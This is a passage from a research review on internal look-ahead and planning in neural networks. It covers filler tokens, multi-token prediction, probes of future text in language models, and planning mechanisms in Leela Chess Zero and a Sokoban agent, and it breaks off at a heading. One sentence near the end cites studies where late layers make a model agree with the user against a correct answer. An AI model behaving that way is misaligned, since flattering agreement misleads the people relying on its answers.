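*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do at filler positions. In one task, the models had to solve a short system of equations and give only the final number. Filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as we would expect if the models use the filler positions to work on the question.

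In another task, the model had to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden states at the filler positions into vocabulary items. The first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. When the model answered correctly, the sum also appeared, in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

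The models also used this information. Brauer and colleagues took the keys and values at the filler positions from one problem and inserted them into a run on another. In a simpler task with one recalled fact, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the two-number task, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler, so the other 41 positions contributed little.

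These features don't help predict the next token, but they are causally used later. They aren't very speculative, because the question has already been asked and the prompt's worked examples show that an answer follows the filler. They could also come from circuit sharing rather than pre-caching, since the weights that solve the problem at the answer position also run at every dot and could produce the same intermediate results there. In the equations task, the computation across the filler was more like the model's usual single pass, spread over more positions, than like written reasoning.

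Better accuracy with filler doesn't by itself show that a model is using the extra positions to work on the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but the gains depended on the task, the model and the choice of filler. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most with no worked examples in the prompt were the ones that helped it most with five or ten.

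Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so the model could not work on the question at those positions. On multiplication without worked examples, the filler tokens still gave some of their benefit, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. Inserting filler states from another problem gives better evidence of preparation, because it moves the model's answer toward the answer to that problem.

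### Training models to look further ahead

Next-token training can fail to produce preparation even when a task needs it. In the star graph task, two paths lead away from a starting point, and the model must write out the one that reaches a given end point. Only the first step is hard, because after that each point has a single onward link. During training the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it can learn to follow the links without learning which path to choose. The losses on later steps are close to zero once the first step is given, so they provide little training signal for choosing the path.

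Multi-token prediction changes the loss. The model gets k output heads, and at each position i it is trained to predict the next k tokens:

ℓ(i) = −(1/k) · [ log p₁(x(i+1)) + log p₂(x(i+2)) + … + log p_k(x(i+k)) ],

where p_m is the probability from head m and x(i+m) is the actual token m steps ahead. In Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, the models used only the first head to generate text, so the other heads affected only training. On star graphs with two paths of five points, next-token training stayed at 50%, equivalent to guessing the path. Predicting just one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples.

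Huang and colleagues proved how this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer. The second head trains the first layer to find the end point, and the second layer then traces the link backward to the point before it. A larger, standard transformer developed similar attention patterns. Multi-token prediction also helped on less artificial problems. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when models predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

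Multi-token prediction rewards look-ahead directly, because later tokens become part of a position's own loss. But it gives no extra incentive to pre-cache information that a later position might need if that information doesn't help predict any of the next k tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a version of multi-token prediction, so information about future tokens in its hidden states may be there only because the model had to predict them.

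*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes latent lookahead training, which gives a model extra steps to use information about later tokens. Before choosing a token, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as input several times. Training requires the resulting states to predict successive later tokens. These states can all attend to one another, so the model can revise its next token based on what it expects to follow. The feedback also carries far more information to the lower layers than a single output token could.

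With a two-layer transformer, this raised accuracy on standard Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%, while the same number of learned filler tokens gave no improvement. On small 4-by-4 puzzles it reached 93.5%, compared with 86% for filler and 78% for ordinary training. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers reached 80%, so depth alone doesn't account for the gain. The benefit was much smaller on mazes, where accuracy rose from 18.5% to 21.5%. When Noci and colleagues added the method to two small pretrained language models, results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and overall about the same as with ordinary training. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead after being pretrained without the method.

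## What does a hidden state hold about text that may never be written?

Language models trained only to predict the next token also hold information about text further ahead. Researchers have recovered some of the next few words, the topic of the next paragraph and, on easier problems, a rough idea of the final answer. They can check these results against what the model goes on to write, but other information, such as a second correct answer or a fact that no question asks for, never appears in the text.

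### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to use single hidden states from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to recover the next four tokens it would produce. Two of their methods used a linear map, either straight to the vocabulary or to a later hidden state, which the model's output layer then turned into a token. The other two copied the hidden state into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. One used a handwritten prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used a prompt trained to bring out as much information as possible. If the state came from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model might produce "New York City".

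The table gives the percentage of tokens that each method recovered from its best layer.

| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Handwritten prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The trained prompt was more than twice as accurate on later tokens as a baseline that guessed each token from the one before it. But the test made later tokens easier to recover. To test "City", for example, Pal and colleagues added "New York" to the unrelated prompt, which makes "City" an easy guess. This probably explains why the handwritten prompt did better at longer distances. The linear maps used only the hidden state, and their accuracy fell with distance. The test also used only places where GPT-J had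 predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text.

Predictable text is a problem for all such experiments. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many later numbers from a hidden state that represents only the current one, because the probe itself can learn the rule. Similarly, a probe that finds "New" in a hidden state can learn that "York" often follows. A successful probe therefore shows that the hidden state contains enough information to predict later text, but the model may have done nothing to prepare for that text. To find out whether it did, researchers need to know how well the text can be predicted without the hidden state. Probes that look for a coming rhyme at the end of a line of verse need a similar control on ordinary text.

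### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of an entire answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, along with the base versions of the same models. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and they had six targets:

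- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim

For the last four targets, the probes clearly beat random guessing. For the first two, their predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The probes also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, and most of the chat models' estimates were only slightly better.

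However, random guessing is a weak baseline because the answer is partly predictable from the prompt. A request for ten reasons usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story that begins on a farm is more likely to include a cow than a shark. A probe could learn these patterns from a hidden state that represents only the prompt. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the information they found influences what the model writes.

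Hanna and Ameisen did test this for the story animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict the animal. For Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The probe worked about as well as in the original study.

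They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At the last token, they replaced the hidden states in every layer with those from the other prompt. Every later position could read the replacements, so if these states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other one. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change at all. The text before the animal also showed little sign of preparation. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals.

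This is good evidence that the hidden states at the end of the prompt don't determine which animal will appear. The swap left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could still have used information from earlier positions. But it may also have predicted a likely animal only when it reached that word.

### The next paragraph

The hidden states at a paragraph break may hold information about a longer stretch of the text ahead. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph from them. One method copied the states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The other converted them with a linear map into a vector that a separate model could turn into text. The table gives the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the reconstructed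 and real paragraphs (1 is the maximum).

| Information available | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| A blank line only | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states were thus about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens, and they mostly revealed its general subject. A language model graded the reconstructions and judged 76% of those from the linear map to be at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the blank line. Only 3% of the linear map's reconstructions shared details and some supporting facts with the real paragraph. Copying the states into an empty prompt produced reconstructions that matched the subject less often, but 15% of them shared such details.

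Most paragraphs continue the subject of the one before. A hidden state that only summarized the text so far would therefore easily beat the blank line, and the last row of the table shows how much the preceding text reveals about the next paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues ran a harder test on Gemma 2 9B, using texts that change subject at the break. They used 20 pairs of topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They copied hidden states from single tokens around the break into an empty prompt and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

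The hidden state at the paragraph break contains the new subject, not just a summary of the previous paragraph. But the subject became readable only when the model was about to write about it. The method may miss earlier signs of the subject, because a model that continues from the middle of a paragraph will normally finish that paragraph first. The model may also have had little need to compute the subject earlier. In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics, so the model could look up the second when it needed it.

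Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole answer from the end of the prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details. Since the prompt usually makes the subject clear, this is weak evidence of preparation.

### The end of a chain of thought

Many models write a chain of thought, a text that works through a problem step by step, before they answer. If a model had already worked out the answer, a probe should be able to find it early in the chain. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Qwen3-32B and in a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained on their 12 tasks. They used a small nonlinear network as the probe to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the chain.

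One of the tasks, Parity, is to say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. A single digit can change the answer, so a probe can't do well by spotting a general trend. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the specially trained model, the probe scored 0.51 when one digit remained to be counted and 0.97 once the model had counted it. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.51 and 0.94.

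Both models did little better than chance on Parity when they had to answer without a chain of thought. This suggests that they could not compute the answer in a single pass through their layers, in which case no early hidden state could have contained it. The short horizon is therefore a limit on what the models can compute in advance, at least for this kind of problem.

On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe did detect signs of the answer within the first few tokens of the chain. But on almost all tasks, the probe was less accurate than the model was when answering immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early states contain a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of reasoning that the model then writes down. This fits the findings of Dong and colleagues, whose multiple-choice test used one of the same sets of commonsense questions and asked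 for only a short explanation before the answer.

Predictable text explains much of the remaining success. The probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, except on tasks like Parity, where the chain repeats a fixed pattern. The probe could also predict the chain's length on Parity, because the chain grows with the length of the input. It could not reliably predict length on Cycle, which asks whether two points in a network are connected, because the chain's length depends on the path between them. A similar explanation may account for some of Dong and colleagues' success in predicting length.

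### Correct answers that the model does not give

When a problem has two correct answers and a model writes one, its hidden states at the prompt may still contain information about the other. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for this information. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3 to find paths through small networks. Each prompt lists the links between numbered points in random order, and the model has to write a path from a start to a goal. Two paths are always correct and a third is a decoy, and the three share no intermediate points. For example, both 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 might lead from point 1 to point 2.

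To measure this, the researchers trained a separate network to compress the hidden states of each prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and another to do the same for paths. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes,

I(A; B) = the sum over all codes a and b of p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is how often the codes a and b occur together. This is zero if one code gives no information about the other. They divided the mutual information between the prompt and the unused correct path by that between the prompt and the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt's hidden states reflect the unused path more strongly than the decoy. The table covers short paths of four points and long paths of six, and the ratios count only problems that the model solved.

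| Training | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, long paths | Ratio, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.92 | 7.60 | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Multi-token | 0.88 | 6.29 | 0.85 | 1.82 |

The models clearly kept information about correct paths they did not take, although much less so on long paths. Multi-token prediction made no consistent difference.

The models may hold this information without having compared the two paths and chosen one. A model can solve the problem by following links backward from the goal, which would pick out points on both correct paths and pass over the decoy. Information about the unused path would then be a by-product of finding the other. There is some evidence for this on short paths, where the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the step at which the model chose the second intermediate point, next to the goal, than with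 the step at which it chose the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also suggest that the models may be working backward. Their method measures only statistical association, so it can't show whether the information about the unused path affects what the model writes.

The same study found that hidden states hold information about tokens further ahead in some tasks than in others. In an artificial grammar governed mostly by local rules, the prompt shared about a fifth as much information with the model's state ten tokens later as with the state that produced the next token. Path-finding showed no such steady decline.

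### Facts that no question asks for

The clearest examples of unused information are facts about a named subject. Completing "Beats Music is owned by" requires only one fact, but Geva and colleagues found that many of the words that can be read from the hidden state at the end of the name are associated with the subject. Their other experiments, on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J, show where this information comes from and how the model selects from it.

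Most of what a hidden state holds about possible later text comes from what the model learned in training and stored in its weights, and only a small part comes from other words in the prompt. When Geva and colleagues switched off the early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token in GPT-2, the share of words associated with the subject fell by about 88%. Switching off attention there, which brings in information from other words in the prompt, reduced the share by less than 30%.

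The selection happens later, at the last token of the prompt. Blocking this position from reading the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", did its greatest damage at earlier layers than blocking it from reading the subject did. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and then use it to find the right fact. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top-ranked word in what at least one attention layer then wrote to the last position. In these cases, the answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000th, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A few answers ranked far down the list could account for much of that average, but it suggests that the model often doesn't single out the required fact in advance.

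The collected information also helps the model extract the answer. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers an early version of the subject's hidden state, before the model had added much to it, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

These figures don't measure how many true facts a hidden state contains, because Geva and colleagues counted a word as associated with a subject if it appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the words they read from GPT-2 included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. Some of what a model collects is probably loose association. Geva and colleagues also studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the process may differ when a model fails to recall a fact.

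### What it costs not to have the question

A model that had already seen the question could compute only what was needed to answer it. Comparing prompts with the same content in a different order gives some idea of how much the model loses by processing text before seeing the question. The simplest method is to repeat the whole prompt, because every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first, including the question.

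Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered immediately, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not help, so the benefit did not come from the extra positions alone. In multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, an order in which the model must process the options before seeing the question if the prompt is not repeated.

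The most striking result came from a task in which the model is given a list of 50 names and has to return the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. To be ready for this question on the first reading, the model would have to number the names in every list it read. Such a speculative feature would almost never be needed, and training does not seem to have produced it reliably. By the second copy of the list, the model has already read the question and can number the names to answer it.

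Repeating only the question has had mixed results. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports gains on mathematical word problems, but the gains fade after two or three readings. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no significant overall improvement on reading comprehension, although accuracy rose by up to 6% for some models. This may be because a word problem contains all the information needed to solve it, while a reading comprehension question depends on a separate passage, which the model still reads only once. Models may also have to be fine-tuned on repeated text to make full use of it, as *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) argues.

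However, putting the question first can also make accuracy much lower. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models reading tests with four answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the options. It fell to 54.5% when the question and options came before the passage, about the same as when they left the passage out.

Ok and Lee's explanation is that the model processes the options before it has seen the passage, so their hidden states can't show which option the passage supports. Several experiments back this up:

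- With the passage first, preventing the options from reading it cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- With the passage last, replacing the options' hidden states with those from the better order raised accuracy by 6.0 percentage points.
- Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.
- Models whose attention runs in both directions had almost no gap between the two orders.

But causal attention doesn't make the failure inevitable. When the passage comes last, its tokens can attend to the question and the options, so the model could compare each sentence with the options as it processes the passage. The models in the study, which had at most nine billion parameters, apparently had not learned to do this well. One possible reason is that questions usually follow the passage in training text. Ok and Lee reject this explanation because base models and chat models had similar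 gaps, and because five worked examples in the less familiar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. But a chat model is trained from a base model, so both could have the same habit from pretraining.

The order matters less when models write out their reasoning. In Ok and Lee's tests, a chain of thought cut the gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points. When Leviathan and colleagues had models reason step by step, repeating the prompt made no significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons. The tokens in a chain of thought come after the whole prompt, so the model can attend to the passage or list with the question available. Leviathan and colleagues note that models trained to reason often start by repeating parts of the user's request.

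## Do game-playing networks look ahead?

Ordinary text rarely has a single right continuation, so it is hard to know what a language model's hidden states should contain if the model looks ahead. Some chess positions have only one winning line of play, which a separate chess program can find. Researchers can then check whether a network's hidden states contain those moves.

The main chess network in this section reads a whole board in one pass and outputs a move, so "later" here refers to moves further on in the game, not to tokens further on in a text. The network cannot store anything between turns, so computing a future move can only help it choose the present one. Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban keep a hidden state from one move to the next, so they can also prepare for later moves.

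### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network is rated over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its sequence positions are the 64 squares of the board. Every square can attend to every other. The score of a move depends only on the final hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square).

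Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. These are the first, second and third moves of the line. The researchers kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the player's moves a probability above 10%. This removed puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve.
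- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%. If Leela failed a puzzle, there would be no reason to expect the best line in its hidden states.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was close to forced.

This left about 22,500 puzzles. For each, the researchers made a second board with a small change, such as a missing pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. They patched hidden states from the altered board into Leela's run on the original, one square and layer at a time.

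The effect is measured in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move was unusually important. Replacing its hidden state at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the target of the first move, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

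Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, helps carry this information to the target square of the first move, where Leela needs it to choose that move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting only the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

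Other heads attend between squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. When the researchers stopped the matching heads from reading the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

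Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. Given the first move's target square t, the probe assigns each square y the score

score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(t)),

where h is the hidden state at a square and U and V are learned matrices. The highest score gives the third move's target square, and a similar formula then gives the square the piece comes from. The probe reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. The untrained copy shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. It doesn't show how well a probe could do using simpler features of the position, such as which pieces attack which squares, so the interventions are the stronger evidence.

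The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. The results are therefore little evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat more accurate than probes on an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle.

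The effect was largest for future moves made just after the opponent captured the piece the player had last moved, and smallest for moves that captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This pattern seemed to hold for the third, fifth and seventh moves alike, which suggests that Leela uses the same mechanism for each. But some heads were more specialized, with L12H12 mattering more in lines that ended in checkmate and L12H17 in lines that did not.

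Probes could recover the opponent's moves to some extent, but patching those moves' target squares had no significant direct effect in any type of position. Jenner and colleagues found the same for the second move, the opponent's reply. The reason is unclear, but they suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

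### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, an agent must push each box on a grid onto a target. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained only by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game. Its network runs its three layers three times before each move. It keeps a separate hidden state for every square and carries these states over to the next move.

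Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, if it ever did. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Each prediction used only the hidden state at that square, yet these probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions from the hidden states usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In example levels, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

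The researchers tested whether the agent uses these routes by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

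*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on a network of the same design, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. A probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. For each of four probes, the table shows how well it predicted the future and how often changing the hidden state along its direction changed the agent's action to match. The last column counts an intervention as successful if it worked for any alternative that didn't obviously ruin the level.

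| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1, %) | Action changed, average (%) | Action changed, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box movements | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent movements | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The agent's own movements were fairly easy to decode, but changing them along the probe's direction had little effect. The agent may not use this information, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found evidence for the second explanation. They inspected the network directly and identified individual entries of the hidden state, called path channels, that represent movement in a given direction. Changing the channels for agent movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7%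 for the probe. The probe had also given weight to entries that only correlated with the agent's path. A failed intervention based on a probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a feature.

The path channels also store plans for later. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one channel holds the direction of the second push well in advance. Another channel, which drives immediate action, takes it over only after the first push. To test how much the agent relies on stored plans, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other channels, which are fewer, reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

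Extra thinking time improves the plans. In the 2024 study, showing the agent the same board for six extra steps before it could move raised its success rate by 4.7%. During these steps, the plans recovered by the probe became longer and more accurate. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

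The agent also makes extra thinking time for itself. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Its plans grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar moments. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, so most of them seem to serve as thinking time.

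### Lines that the networks do not play

Jenner and colleagues studied only the line that Leela chose. To find out whether Leela also represents alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good and to which Leela gave similar probabilities. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as we would expect if the lines compete and damaging one favors the other. When lines compete this way, a representation of the line that Leela rejects still affects its output by taking probability away from the move it plays.

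In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a newer version of Leela. They replaced its attention and feed-forward blocks with sparse features and traced which features supported each candidate move. Different moves had largely separate pathways. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than a queen move that delivered immediate checkmate (28.8%). Lin and colleagues traced this to features that put too much weight on defense.

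In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layers to the hidden states of each earlier layer to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

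Leela's look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one, which suggested that the late layers favor safe play. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

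That result supports their explanation, but steering toward risk should help with most puzzles that require a sacrifice. In a more general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward block, which is better evidence that the late layers override a solution.

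The Sokoban agent can also represent two routes at once, but it soon suppresses one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues found no simultaneous plans in 2024, but in a later study they built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active. The agent's choice depends largely on which route connects to the target first, which is a much cruder test than working out the result of each plan. Because the suppression is so quick, a probe applied a few steps later would miss the rejected route.

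### Could pattern recognition explain the results?

A network could represent future moves without working through them one by one. It may have learned a pattern that covers several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook. To recognize this pattern, it would have to check that the rook can reach h4. The hidden state at h4 would then be important, and a probe could learn to recover the rook move. So neither result shows that Leela has a general method for calculating ahead.

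Filtering puzzles with a weaker network doesn't rule out pattern matching. Leela has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the small network, so it could have learned more patterns, and more complicated ones. The dependence on checkmates and types of capture fits this explanation. So does the weak effect of the opponent's replies, since step-by-step calculation would normally have to take those replies into account. But the piece-movement heads seem to work out consequences from squares the pieces have not yet reached, and the same mechanism appears to serve several future moves. Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

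Unfamiliar positions should help to distinguish a general method from learned patterns, because a general method should keep working where the patterns no longer apply. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer trained to imitate chess moves. The transformer reliably followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data, but only partly adapted its strategy to variants of chess with different starting positions. This suggests a mixture of general rules and learned patterns, although this was a different network and the test didn't examine look-ahead directly.

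The case against pure pattern recognition is much stronger in Sokoban, because Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that build the network's plan. These weights extend a route from one square to the next, and they are the same everywhere on the board. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another can form. The network was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4. Memorized board patterns would be unlikely to work on a board that large. The network still relies on shortcuts, such as a preference for continuing in a straight line.

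### What carries over to language models

Leela is about the size of GPT-2 small, so a fairly small transformer can, in a single pass, compute a move that has not been played and use it in its current output. Language models could in principle do the same with a later word. The forgotten puzzles may also have a counterpart in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which late layers override a correct answer to follow false examples in the prompt or to agree with the user.

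But these networks are trained differently from language models. Leela learns to match the moves that a search through future positions prefers, so looking ahead directly improves its present output. The Sokoban agent earns most of its reward by finishing a level, so training favors moves that make later success possible. Next-token pretraining doesn't directly reward looking ahead or setting up later success. Reinforcement learning on whole answers is closer to the Sokoban case, because the reward can depend on how an answer ends.

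These game-playing networks also differ from language models in architecture. Leela's squares can all attend to one another, so information can flow from the target square of a future move to the target square of the present one. In a language model, later tokens don't exist yet, so the model has to represent them at positions it has already reached. The Sokoban network feeds its full hidden state back into its first layer and can keep improving one plan. An ordinary language model lacks this feedback, even when filler tokens give it extra computation.

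Language models that play games are a more direct comparison, and they show less sign of general look-ahead. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models played decently in positions like those in their training data, but made worse moves and more illegal ones as positions became less familiar. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the lines of play that models explored in their written reasoning, then used those lines to predict the models' moves. The moves did not reflect the deeper parts of the search. This result concerns written reasoning, so it does not show what the models compute within a single forward pass.

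## When does anticipation count as planning?

The Sokoban agent's plans affect both where a box ends up and the moves that take it there. The counterpart in a language model would be a representation of a later word that leads the model to write that word and also affects the words before it. Researchers disagree about how much of this to require before calling something planning.

### Three definitions

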